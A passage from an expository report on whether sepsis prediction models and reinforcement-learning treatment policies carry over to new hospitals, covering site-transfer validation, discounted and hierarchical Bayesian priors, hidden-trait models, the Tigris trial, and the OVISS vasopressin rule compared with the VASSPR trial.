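Reweighting also assumes that patients of each kind respond the same way at both sites. If the risk of death with the vasopressor in severe cases were 20% at B instead of 11%, the true overall risk there would be 18.1%. The reweighted estimate would still be 10%, because it uses only outcomes from A.

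### Sepsis Watch in four new emergency departments

Some medical models do perform well at new hospitals. Sepsis Watch, developed at Duke University in North Carolina, predicts which emergency patients will develop sepsis. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. One of the study's two main measures was the AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random case with sepsis than to a random case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four departments.

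A preprint of the study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, also gives the share of sepsis cases the model would catch if each department set its alert threshold so that 20% of alerts were correct:

| Emergency department | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 0.919 | 76.2% |
| Barberton | 0.906 | 70.9% |
| Green | 0.960 | 27.0% |
| Wadsworth | 0.928 | 61.2% |

The Green department had the best AUROC and by far the worst detection rate. This can happen because the share of correct alerts depends on how common sepsis is, while the AUROC doesn't. The result is still encouraging, although all four departments belong to one health system. The comparison with Duke is less clear, because the preprint gives AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.943 for the original model there. The definition of sepsis also required a blood culture order, so some of the accuracy may come from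 predicting whether doctors will order one.

Other sepsis models have transferred less well to new hospitals. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), a model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.84 on American test data but only 0.67 on 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. The Berlin database had no microbiology results, so the researchers inferred a suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics, and this new definition may explain part of the drop. The model's inputs also included which readings were missing, which the researchers acknowledge may reflect a hospital's testing habits.

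*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for the Epic Sepsis Model version 2 at four large American health systems. The paper advises hospitals to validate the model on their own patients before relying on it.

### Why accurate predictions don't validate a treatment policy

Sepsis Watch predicts what will happen to patients under the care they usually get, but choosing a treatment policy requires knowing what would happen if that care changed. Suppose doctors at two hospitals give a vasopressor to half the patients in the same clinical state and fluid to the other half. At the first hospital, 4% die with the vasopressor and 6% with fluid. At the second, the figures are reversed. A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for these patients is correct at both hospitals, but giving them all the vasopressor would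 lower mortality by one percentage point at the first and raise it by one at the second.

A prediction model may even contain almost no information about treatment. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* tested whether knowing clinicians' actions helps predict changes in sepsis severity. In preliminary results, adding the actions did not significantly improve the predictions. The researchers had suspected that the recorded actions and outcomes vary too little to learn from. A model that ignored treatment could then predict well at every hospital, but its accuracy would not test any claim about what a drug does.

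Zhao adds that a policy has to work in the states patients reach after it has changed their treatment. Suppose a policy gives far less fluid than local doctors do. Some of its patients will reach states that were rare under the local doctors' care, and a model can be wrong about these patients even if it is accurate for nearly everyone in the local records. A check against old records therefore covers less of a policy the further that policy departs from usual practice.

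### How a correct prediction can lead to the wrong treatment

*2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) simulates a decision maker who applies Bayes' rule perfectly but starts with one mistaken belief. A model predicts the patient's outcome without using the treatment as an input. The decision maker uses the prediction as evidence about how well the treatment works, then chooses a dose.

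One of their examples can be solved by hand. A patient's outcome, where higher is better, is

Y = X + E × A + noise

Here X is the patient's initial health, A is the dose relative to a reference level, and E is the effect of one unit of dose. Past patients received an average dose of 1, and the true value of E is 1, so the ideal prediction is X + 1. For a patient with X = 1, the model predicts 2.

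A doctor who knows that the average past dose was 1 solves 2 = 1 + E × 1 and correctly concludes that the effect is 1. If the doctor is instead wrongly certain that the average was −1, the equation becomes 2 = 1 − E, and the effect appears to be −1. The doctor then withholds the drug as harmful, and the patient's expected outcome is 1 instead of 2. Without the prediction, the same doctor would have expected the drug to help and given it.

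In the main simulations, Nyberg and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 synthetic patients and had the decision maker choose between doses of 10 and 20. They ran each setting 50 times. When the decision maker was wrong only about the treatment's effect, the prediction largely corrected the mistake and improved some decisions. When the mistake was about how doctors had treated past patients, the prediction sometimes led to worse outcomes than no prediction. In a version where the model had the wrong mathematical form, a moderate mistake about what the past patients were like could also cause harm.

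The mistaken prior here is a belief about where the data came from, not a Dirichlet prior on transitions. But a hospital that imports a model could easily make this mistake, because its doctors don't know how the first hospital treated its patients. The simulations used linear equations and a perfectly rational user, so they show that the harm is possible but don't measure how often it would happen. Nyberg and colleagues recommend fully documenting the training data and training users. In the worked example, telling the doctor the average past dose is enough to correct the decision.

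### How many local patients it takes to detect a shift

Before using an imported policy, a hospital can check for a shift by comparing the policy's transition table with records of patients its own doctors have treated. The calculations below assume that the original site's figures are known exactly, that the false-alarm rate is at most about 5%, and that the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

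Differences in who arrives are the easiest to check, because the hospital doesn't have to wait for outcomes. If the rates of septic shock were 23.3% at the original site and 31.3% locally, as Niemantsverdriet and colleagues reported, about 185 local patients would be enough to detect the difference. The hospital can also count missing readings and measure how far its patients are from the nearest cluster centre. All these checks can come out well even if local patients respond differently to treatment from those at the original site.

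To check the death risk, the hospital needs data on patient outcomes. Suppose the imported table gives a 2% risk of death with the vasopressor. With ten local patients, the hospital could raise an alarm after two or more deaths, which would happen only 1.6% of the time if the local risk were also 2%. But if the local risk is really 10%, two or more of the ten patients would die only 26% of the time, so a sample the size of the running example would usually miss a fivefold difference.

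| True local risk, if the table gives 2% | Local patients needed | Deaths that raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 | 4 |
| 4% | about 420 | 14 |
| 3% | about 1,470 | 39 |

Differences in common outcomes take fewer patients to detect. If the table gives a 70% chance of improving by the next decision and the local figure is 50%, roughly 40 patients are enough. A hospital should therefore compare all the next states, not just deaths.

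Checking a whole table is much harder. The AI Clinician's table has 18,750 rows, and giving each one 54 local transitions would take about a million transitions, or 70,000 patients with records of average length, even if doctors used every treatment equally often. If the true risk were 2% in every row, the four-death alarm would still go off in about 430 rows by chance. A more realistic plan is to group similar rows and concentrate on the treatments the policy would use more often than local doctors do.

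An alarm also doesn't identify its cause. In the example of mild and severe cases, site B's death rate is five times as high as A's even though patients respond to treatment the same way at both sites, so the hospital has to compare patients of similar severity. Even then, a higher risk doesn't show that a different treatment would be better. Suppose the local death risk is 10% with the vasopressor and 6% with fluid. Detecting that the vasopressor is worse requires about 570 patients on each treatment. The two groups must also be comparable, and in ordinary records they rarely are.

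### Checking after every patient

Checks before launch can't rule out a later shift. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* warns that changes in practice over time can make sepsis models less accurate, so even the hospital that supplied the records may need to look for one.

Repeating an ordinary test after every patient gives too many false alarms. A test based on Ville's inequality, which Bengio and colleagues used for their harm bound, avoids this. The hospital starts a score at 1 and multiplies it by 5 after each death (10% divided by 2%) and by 0.918 after each survival (90% divided by 98%). If the true risk is 2%, the score doesn't rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the hospital checks it.

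Two deaths among the first four patients raise this alarm, as do three among the first 24. If the true risk is 10%, the alarm sounds after 36 to 55 patients on average, by which time about four or five will have died. Zhao also recommends monitoring the treatments given, the quality of the data and how often clinicians override the advice, and holding a review or returning to the previous practice if any of these changes materially. Some of these changes can appear before the deaths occur.

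## Priors that allow patient groups to differ

A modeller can choose a prior that treats site A's patients as evidence about site B but allows the two sites' transition tables to differ. This avoids both pooling the sites' records and ignoring A's. Every such prior replaces the assumption of a shared table with another assumption, and the bound then depends on that new assumption.

### Counting site A's patients at a discount

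The simplest method is to multiply A's counts by a weight between 0 and 1 before adding them to the prior. With a weight of one tenth, A's 900 patients and 18 deaths count as 90 patients and 1.8 deaths. Adding the prior from the running example and B's own 10 deaths among 100 patients gives a mean risk at B of

(1 + 1.8 + 10) / (3 + 90 + 100) = 6.6%

From B's data alone, the mean is 10.7%. The weight matters a great deal:

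| Weight on A's records | Patients borrowed from A | Posterior mean at B | 95% credible bound at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| 5% | 45 | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| 10% | 90 | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 450 | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 900 | 2.9% | 3.8% |

If the true risk at B is 10%, even a weight of one tenth is too large, because it gives a bound of 9.8%, slightly below the true risk.

This assumes that A's patients resemble B's closely enough to justify the weight they are given. If they don't, capping A's contribution is safer than discounting it by a fixed percentage. Suppose both sites send ten times as many records. If A's weight stays at one tenth, the bound at B falls to 7.2%, so the extra data makes it worse. If the modeller instead caps A's contribution at 90 patients, B's 1,000 patients outweigh them and the bound is 10.9%, which is above the true risk.

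### Tigris: an earlier trial at 75% weight

Tigris, a recent sepsis trial, used a discounted prior, and its main result depended on the discount. The trial tested polymyxin B haemoadsorption, which passes the patient's blood through a cartridge that binds endotoxin, a toxin from certain bacteria. An earlier trial, EUPHRATES, had found no overall benefit in 450 patients, but a later analysis suggested that the treatment helped those with severe organ failure and an intermediate level of endotoxin. Among 179 such patients, 36.7% of those treated died within 28 days, compared with 47.2% of the others.

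In *Polymyxin B hemoadsorption in endotoxic septic shock*, Legrand, Neyra and colleagues (2026) defend their Tigris trial. They calculate that a conventional trial would have needed 592 patients, whereas Tigris enrolled 157. The prior made up part of the difference by giving the data from 179 earlier patients 75% weight, equivalent to adding about 134 patients. Nearly half the evidence in the main analysis therefore came from before the trial.

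The review *Extracorporeal Blood Purification Techniques in Septic Shock* reports that 41 of 106 treated patients (39%) and 23 of 51 controls (45%) died within 28 days. The posterior probability of benefit was 95.3%, just above the investigators' 95% threshold for success. NephJC's *Bayesian leash*, a sceptical appraisal from a nephrology journal club, points out that the prior alone gave a probability of 94.2%.

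| Weight on the earlier patients | Probability of benefit at 28 days |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 80% |
| 50% | 89.9% |
| 75% (planned) | 95.3% |
| 100% | 97.1% |

Any weight below 72% would have missed the threshold. The 90-day result is much less sensitive to the weight, with a probability of benefit above 98% at every weight. Its weaknesses are that doctors knew who had received the treatment and that mortality among controls was 60.8%, which NephJC considers unusually high.

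Legrand and colleagues reply that they fixed the weight in advance, reported the results for every weight, and used nearly the same entry criteria as for the earlier subgroup. This answers any suspicion that they picked the weight to suit the result. NephJC goes too far in claiming that the weight "guaranteed" success. While planning the trial, Tomlinson, Al-Khafaji and colleagues (2023, *Bayesian methods*) calculated that if 44% of patients died in both groups, the probability of benefit would be 86.5%, well short of the threshold.

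But the prior made a false positive more likely, as Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge. In their examples, mortality of 37% with treatment and 44% without was just enough for a trial to count as a success. If the treatment did nothing and mortality was 44% in both groups, a trial of that size would show a difference at least that large about one time in five. Legrand and colleagues put the probability of wrongly concluding benefit at less than 1%. That figure probably averages over the prior, under which the treatment has only a 5.8% chance of being useless or harmful.

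The discount also doesn't correct the prior's most likely error. Researchers singled out the subgroup because its results looked good, so the difference they saw probably overstates the benefit. Legrand and colleagues call this the winner's curse and say that the 25% discount is meant to mitigate it. But a discount only makes the prior less certain, without changing its most likely effect. To account for the winner's curse, a modeller should also move the prior's centre towards no effect.

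### Letting the data choose the weight

Tomlinson and colleagues also considered a commensurate prior, which gives the old data more weight when the new data agree with them. When mortality was 37% in one group and 44% in the other, the probability of benefit was 89.7% under this prior and 95.7% under the fixed weight. When mortality was 44% in both groups, the probabilities were 68.3% and 86.5%. The observed difference in Tigris was a little over six percentage points, so the commensurate prior would probably have left the 28-day result below the threshold.

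In the two-site example, a simple version of this idea is to choose the weight that makes B's records most probable. That weight is a little over 1%, which gives B a mean risk of 9.8%. With 100 local patients, the conflict between 2% and 10% is obvious, so the method gives A almost no weight.

An adaptive weight can fail badly when there are few local patients. Suppose B has records of only ten patients, all of whom survived. Those records don't conflict with A's 2%, so the method gives A full weight and the credible bound at B is 2.9%. But if the true risk at B were 10%, all ten patients would survive 35% of the time. An adaptive weight protects against a difference between sites only once there are enough local data to reveal it, and by then the hospital has less need for A's data.

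### Learning how much sites vary

With records from several sites, the modeller can estimate how much sites differ instead of choosing a discount. A hierarchical prior does this by treating each site's risk as a draw from a distribution of risks across sites. If θⱼ is the death risk at site *j*, and dⱼ of its nⱼ patients died, the model is

θⱼ ~ Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ)

dⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, θⱼ)

Here μ is the average risk across sites and κ describes how similar the sites are. Both have their own priors, and the records from all the sites update them. For a whole row of the transition table, a Dirichlet distribution replaces the beta.

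If μ and κ were known, the posterior mean at site *j* would be

(κμ + dⱼ) / (κ + nⱼ)

So the prior in effect adds κ imaginary patients to each site's data, based on the other sites. With μ at 5% and κ at 50, the estimate for B is 12.5/150, or 8.3%, and the estimate for A is 20.5/950, or 2.2%. The prior changes B's estimate noticeably but hardly changes A's, because A has nine times as many patients.

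But κ depends on the number of sites, and hospitals usually have data from only a few. Suppose A and B have so many patients that their risks are known exactly, and a third site, C, has no records. If the three sites are random draws from the same distribution, C is equally likely to have the lowest, middle or highest risk, so it has a one in three chance of being riskier than both A and B, however many patients those two have. By the same argument, the highest risk among the known sites is a 95% upper bound for a new site only if there are at least 19 known sites.

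A modeller can improve on this by assuming a shape for the distribution, though not by much with only two or three sites. The figures in the table are calculated by assuming that the log-odds of death, ln(θ / (1 − θ)), follow a normal distribution across sites, with the standard uninformative prior for its mean and spread.

| Known sites | 95% upper bound on the risk at a new site |
|---|---|
| 2 (risks of 2% and 10%) | 99.8% |
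| 3 (2%, 4.5% and 10%) | 45% |
| 10 (same mean and spread as the three) | 19.5% |
| 30 (same mean and spread as the three) | 17% |

With two sites, the bound is almost uninformative. A more informative prior for the spread would lower the bound, but it would then depend mostly on that prior.

These priors replace the assumption of a shared table with exchangeability, which means that the new site could as easily have been any of the others. If every known site is an intensive care unit and the new one is an emergency department, exchangeability fails, and so does any bound for the new site that relies on the others. As the new site collects its own records, they gradually outweigh the κ imaginary patients.

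Some researchers hope to deal with site differences through federated learning, in which hospitals train one model together without exchanging patient records. The survey *Beyond Prediction* (2025) presents it as a remedy that researchers have demonstrated on sepsis data from several hospitals. Training across hospitals exposes the model to more varied patients, but it doesn't remove the differences in how patients at each site respond to treatment.

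*FOVA* (2025), a general federated method, allows sites to differ in both their initial states and their transition dynamics, and defines a measure of the difference. It still optimises a single policy for the best average result, counting each site equally. With the earlier fluid risks of 3% at A and 6% at B, the equal-weight averages are 6% for the vasopressor and 4.5% for fluid, so the shared policy gives everyone fluid. Fluid is the better choice at B, but at A it results in one more death per hundred patients than the vasopressor would.

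### Patients with hidden traits

Differences between patients at one site can matter as much as differences between sites. A hidden-parameter MDP gives each patient a few unobserved traits, written *w*, that stay fixed throughout treatment and alter the transition probabilities. The table entry P(s′ | s, a) becomes P(s′ | s, a, w). The agent starts with a prior over *w* and updates it as the patient responds.

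Suppose half the patients in the woman's state are responsive to the vasopressor and half are resistant:

| Outcome at the next decision | Responsive | Resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | 80% | 20% |
| Stays the same | 19% | 69% |
| Dies | 1% | 11% |

Before treatment, her risk of death is the average, 6%. If she gets the drug and stays the same, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she is resistant from 50% to 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.19), or 78%, and her risk of death with a second dose is 8.8%. If she stays the same again, the risk is 10.3%. If she had improved after the first dose, her risk in a later episode of the same kind would be 3%. An agent with a single shared table would estimate 6% in all these cases.

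This also lets the agent keep track of whether a drug has already failed, which the fixed policies of Valdettaro and Faisal could not do. But it can learn about the woman only from responses that she survives. It has to learn from other patients' records how an unchanged condition relates to the risk of death, and for her first dose it has to assume the average risk, whatever her type.

The bound is reliable only if the list of types includes every patient's true type. If a patient belongs to an unlisted third type with a 30% risk, the agent's estimate can never exceed 11%, however badly she responds. This is the realizability problem of the Bayesian harm bound, applied to each patient.

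### The HIV simulations of 2017

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris introduced hidden-parameter MDPs. Their original version required every patient in the training data to go through the same combinations of states and treatments, which is impractical for real patients. Killian, Konidaris and colleagues (2017) removed this requirement in *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*. They used a Bayesian neural network, which has a distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, and gave it the state, the treatment and five hidden numbers for each patient as inputs.

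The researchers tested the method on simulated patients with HIV. Six blood markers described a patient's state, and every five days the agent chose one of two classes of drug, both, or neither. Each course of treatment lasted 200 decisions, or 1,000 days. The researchers created different patients by randomly varying the simulator's 22 parameters, which covered processes such as infection and cell death. The agent started with data from five patients and then had to treat a new one.

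After one exploratory course with the new patient, the hidden-trait model produced the best policy of the five methods. A version in which the traits could only combine linearly came second, and a single average model for all patients came third. A model trained only on the new patient's first course was too inaccurate to be useful, and an agent without a model needed far more courses.

The comparison supports the idea that a patient's early responses can personalise a shared model, but the test conditions were favourable. The five training patients supplied 500 courses each, equivalent to nearly 1,400 years of treatment per person. The exploratory course alone would take almost three years. Killian and colleagues also excluded simulated patients whose disease behaved unstably, which a hospital can't do.

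In a toy navigation problem with two types of agent, the model's uncertainty for an agent of one type was three times as large in an area that only the other type had explored as in an area familiar to the agent's own type. A risk estimate should reflect this difference, but pooled counts would have treated both areas as well known. Killian and colleagues don't prove a bound, though, and the network only approximates the posterior.

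### Patient-specific dynamics since 2025

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to compare policies for the whole population, for clusters of similar patients, and for individuals. Wang and colleagues train a separate simulator on each patient's record, using septic patients from MIMIC-III and a synthetic dataset of patients with acutely low blood pressure. The level of personalisation materially changed the results. However, one intensive care stay provides very little data about treatments the patient didn't receive, so a simulator trained on it depends heavily on its built-in physiological equations. The paper leaves open the harder problem of inferring a new patient's traits.

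Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this problem in prostate cancer in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*. Continuous treatment kills drug-sensitive cells and leaves resistant ones to grow without competition, so doctors have tried pausing the drug when the tumour shrinks. In a pilot trial with 17 patients, they paused it when PSA, a blood marker of tumour size, fell below half its starting level, and resumed it when PSA returned to its starting level. The hidden traits in Xie and colleagues' model are the tumour's initial mix of cells and how strongly those cells compete and grow. The agent infers these traits from past PSA readings and treatments.

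In simulation, the average time before the cancer progressed was 50.35 months under the learned policy, compared with 29.58 months under the trial's rule. The simulation model was fitted to only 32 patients and assumes that they share the same competition and growth strengths. A policy trained on exact PSA readings lost a substantial part of its advantage when the readings had random errors of up to about 20%.

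Xie and colleagues also bound the gap between a learned policy's average result and the best possible average, given *N* patients sampled at random from the population. With four hidden traits, the bound shrinks roughly as one over the fourth root of *N*, so halving it takes about 16 times as many patients. More readings from the same patients don't tighten the bound, just as more patients from sites A and B don't reveal the risk at C. A simulator can generate any number of patients, but the bound then applies to the simulated population. Because the bound covers only the average result, it can hold even if the policy harms patients with a rare combination of traits.

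To allow for a different population, another policy was trained against an opponent that could shift the simulated patients' dynamics within limits. It lost almost no performance under the original model and did much better than the other policies when the dynamics shifted. This is more encouraging than the serious worst-case losses in intensive care transfers, although training and testing both used the same basic equations for tumour growth. Such a policy has worst-case protection only against shifts within the limits chosen for it.

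Hidden traits also bring back the problem of the sturdy and frail patients. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) simulates a nine-hour treatment episode in which frailty and other illnesses influence both the doctor's choice and the outcome but are not recorded. A model built by averaging the data mispredicted how patients' conditions changed. A corrected model, which used recorded variables as stand-ins for the hidden traits, had consistently smaller errors from the second step onwards. The correction needs suitable stand-ins, and nobody can tell from the records whether they are suitable.

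### When the dynamics change over time

So far each patient's traits have stayed fixed, but treatment can change how a patient responds. *Belief-Space Control for Personalized Cancer Treatment via Active Inference* (Sargun, Tulay and Koksal, 2026) models cancer treatments that permanently alter the transition table. Each treatment moves the table part of the way towards a new one, at a rate that depends on the patient's hidden category. For example, if each dose moves a row a fifth of the way from a 2% death risk towards 10%, the risk is 3.6% after one dose and 4.9% after two. Counts from patients who had just started treatment would then understate the risk for those treated for longer. The paper treats the rates as known, but they would be hard to estimate from clinical data.

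Patient dynamics can also change for everyone at a hospital. The agent can keep updating its Dirichlet counts after every patient, but hundreds of old records will outweigh the new ones, just as A's records outweighed B's in the pooled row.

One remedy is to let old counts fade. Pranger and colleagues do this for their traffic-light shield, following earlier work by Bertuccelli and How. After each observation, every parameter is multiplied by a factor λ below 1, and the parameter for the outcome that occurred then gains 1:

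αⱼ ← λαⱼ + 1 for the observed outcome

αⱼ ← λαⱼ for every other outcome

An observation made *k* patients ago therefore counts as λᵏ of a patient. However many patients the agent sees, the total weight of the observations can't settle above 1 / (1 − λ), which is ten patients when λ is 0.9.

This rule is dangerous when applied to treatment because it fades the prior along with the records. If the agent starts from Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) with λ at 0.9 and 50 patients in a row survive, the prior's one imaginary death shrinks to 0.005 of a patient. The 95% credible bound on the death risk is then practically zero, even though the agent has the equivalent of only ten patients' data. Without fading, the bound would be 5.6%. If the true risk were 2%, 50 patients would all survive 36% of the time, so this failure would be common.

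The modeller can avoid it by fading only the observed counts and leaving the prior unchanged. With λ at 0.9, an endless run of survivors then gives the same posterior death risk as the ten patients in the running example. A larger λ gives a tighter bound but a slower response to change. The last column of the table is calculated without the prior and assumes a long history at the old risk.

| λ | Most patients the agent can remember | 95% credible bound after a long run of survivors | Expected estimate 100 patients after the risk rises from 2% to 10% |
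|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 22.1% | 10.0% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.9% | 7.1% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.8% |

Fading assumes that the table hardly changes over the length of the agent's memory, instead of assuming that it never changes. If the table changes faster, the credible bound can be too low until the old counts have faded. Even if the table never changes, the estimate doesn't settle on the true risk unless λ moves towards 1. In the traffic experiments λ was 0.3, so the agent effectively remembered fewer than two observations. That may suit a junction with a constant flow of cars, but it would be useless for estimating the risk of a rare death.

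*Adaptive digital twins for predictive decision-making* (Varetti, Torzoni and colleagues, 2026) applies Bayesian updating to a simulated railway bridge. As sensor data arrive, the system revises the probabilities of deterioration and adjusts the maintenance policy to match. Engineers can monitor one bridge for years, but a septic patient's record is short, so an agent's estimates for that patient have to rely mostly on data from other patients.

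A hospital could instead keep all its counts, without fading them, until a statistical test detects a change, and then start again. Pranger and colleagues suggest such tests for deciding when to rebuild a shield, and the alarm based on Ville's inequality would also work. After the reset, the bounds would be wide again, which is appropriate because the hospital would have seen few patients under the new conditions.

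## Early vasopressin in septic shock: a learned rule and a randomised trial

An agent that learns from records can't detect when those records are misleading, but a randomised trial can sometimes reveal it. Researchers have produced both a learned rule for when to add the drug vasopressin in sepsis and a large trial of a related strategy. In the records, patients did better when their treatment matched the rule. The trial found little difference between starting early and starting late. The results don't contradict each other, because the two studies addressed different questions, but the trial is a reason to be careful with the result from the records.

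### A rule learned in California

Vasopressin is a hormone that doctors use as a second vasopressor, usually when norepinephrine alone doesn't raise blood pressure enough. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the usual advice is to add it once the norepinephrine dose reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min). No trial had established that threshold, and practice varied widely.

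Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), used reinforcement learning to look for a better rule for starting vasopressin. They learned the rule from data on 3,608 patients at five California hospitals who were already on norepinephrine. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the agent chose whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ function and norepinephrine dose. The researchers then tested the rule on data from 628 more patients at the same hospitals and 10,217 patients at 227 other American hospitals.

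In the records from the other hospitals, the rule differed from practice mainly in how many patients it would treat:

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 µg/kg/min | 0.20 µg/kg/min |
| Median lactate at the start | 3.6 mmol/L | 2.5 mmol/L |

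The medians come from different groups of patients, because at least 5,698 people who would have received vasopressin under the rule never did. The one-hour gap in timing therefore understates how much the rule would change care.

In an off-policy estimate, the rule scored 31 reward points higher than the doctors, with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 52. For the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the interval was −48 to 129.

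For their main result on deaths, Kalimouttou and colleagues checked each hour whether the doctors' action matched the rule's. The odds of death in hospital, meaning deaths divided by survivors, were lower when it did (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The paper doesn't convert this ratio into deaths per hundred patients. As a rough guide, an odds ratio of 0.81 over a whole stay would take mortality from 40% to 35%.

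This number compares care that matched the rule with care that differed from it, and withholding vasopressin when the rule advised waiting also counted as a match. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* wrongly describes it as the effect of starting vasopressin earlier, compared with usual care. The same article quotes Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor, who cautions that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

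### What the interval leaves out

The interval from 0.73 to 0.91 covers sampling error, but not unrecorded reasons why some patients got vasopressin earlier than others.

Suppose early vasopressin makes no difference to anyone. Of 2,000 patients, half have an attentive team that finds the infection quickly and also tends to start vasopressin early:

| Team | Patients | Mortality | Given vasopressin early |
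|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 1,000 | 30% | 600 |
| Less attentive | 1,000 | 45% | 300 |

Of the 900 patients treated early, 315 (35%) die, compared with 435 (39.5%) of the other 1,100. The odds ratio is 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.99), although the drug had no effect. With a hundred times as many patients, the interval narrows to 0.81 to 0.84.

A bound on the risk of death fails here, as it did for the sturdy and frail patients. With 90,000 patients treated early, the 95% credible bound is 35.3%, but 37.5% would die if every patient got the drug early.

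Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that their data lacked the source of infection and when doctors controlled it. They also suggest that early vasopressin may reflect closer monitoring. In *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its example, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) add antibiotics and culture results to the missing causes.

To measure how strong such a cause would have to be, OVISS reports an E-value of 1.46. For a common outcome like death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, so 0.81 becomes 0.90. If R is 1 divided by this, or 1.11, then

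E = R + √(R(R − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

An unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it were linked to both matching care and survival by a risk ratio of 1.46 each. The paper describes a factor that raises both matching and mortality, but that would make the rule look worse. The same formula gives 1.27 for the upper end of the interval, 0.91, so a weaker factor could widen the interval to include no effect. Prompt, correct antibiotics could plausibly be linked that strongly to both matching care and survival.

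The researchers also ran two tests that should show no effect if the analysis is sound. In the first, matching the rule did not predict death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. A missed infection wouldn't favour odd hours either, so this test couldn't have caught the problem. In the second, they replaced the learned rule with one that starts vasopressin in everybody two hours after shock begins. Matching that rule had no clear association with death (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). The second test is better evidence, because if attentive teams just started the drug very early, their patients should have done well when matching this rule too.

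Other checks weakened the result. Adding hospital and unit characteristics to the analysis of the Pennsylvania patients gave an odds ratio of 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 1.01). Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 gave 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). With two-hour steps, or with equal weights on the parts of the reward, the association was no longer statistically significant. The researchers calculated the published interval with all these choices fixed. OVISS also averages readings within each hour, so it would have the time-misalignment error if it paired those averages with a drug started in the same hour.

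The reward itself may favour vasopressin. According to Murray and colleagues, the agent lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, so repeated reductions could outweigh a death. Vasopressin reliably lowers the norepinephrine dose a patient needs, so this reward could lead an agent to recommend it even if it saved no lives.

A much smaller study suggests that better outcomes among patients whose care matches a rule may be weak evidence for the rule. de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin only once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they didn't, and the association remained after adjustment. OVISS would have started many patients below that dose, yet following either rule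 was associated with lower mortality. Both rules may be good, but the associations could also have other causes. A patient who never needed much norepinephrine automatically counted as following the hospital's protocol, and in both studies well-organised care may match rules more often. de Nadal also found that irregular heartbeats were more common after premature starts, though the comparison included only 57 patients.

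### The VASSPR trial

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the VASSPR trial, which compared two strategies for when to start vasopressin. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho each began with a randomly chosen strategy and switched to the other every month. Under the lower-threshold strategy, the hospital recommended vasopressin once other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. Under the higher-threshold strategy, it recommended waiting until they reached 0.4 µg/kg/min. The trial enrolled every adult who received a vasopressor for septic shock, and doctors could ignore the recommendation.

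Each hospital used both strategies in turn, so attentive teams should have treated similar numbers of patients under each. Causes that nobody thought to record should also be balanced between the two strategies.

HealthDay (2026), a medical news service, reports results for 3,959 patients. Within 28 days, 31.8% died under the lower-threshold strategy and 33.0% under the higher one. HealthDay gives no confidence interval for this 1.2-percentage-point difference. If the trial had two equal groups of independent patients, a rough 95% interval would put mortality under the lower threshold between 4.1 points lower and 1.7 points higher than under the higher threshold. The trial's planned analysis also accounts for hospitals and patients' characteristics, so its interval should differ somewhat.

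Europa Press, a Spanish news agency, quotes lead investigator Ithan Peltan as saying that it is safe to wait before giving an expensive drug that a patient may not need. It also reports slightly more cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, with early treatment. Waiting is a reasonable policy on this evidence, but the trial hasn't shown that the two strategies are equally good, because the rough interval is consistent with early treatment preventing up to four deaths per hundred patients.

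The strategies also differed less in practice than they were designed to. Among patients likely to be treated differently under the two thresholds, 68.0% received vasopressin under the lower threshold and 42.7% under the higher one. The median peak dose of other vasopressors before vasopressin was 0.14 µg/kg/min under the lower threshold and 0.34 µg/kg/min under the higher one.

### How far the two results can be compared

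VASSPR did not test the OVISS rule.

| | OVISS | VASSPR |
|---|---|---|
| What it compared | Care that matched the rule in a given hour with care that didn't | Hospital advice to start at 0.1 with advice to start at 0.4 |
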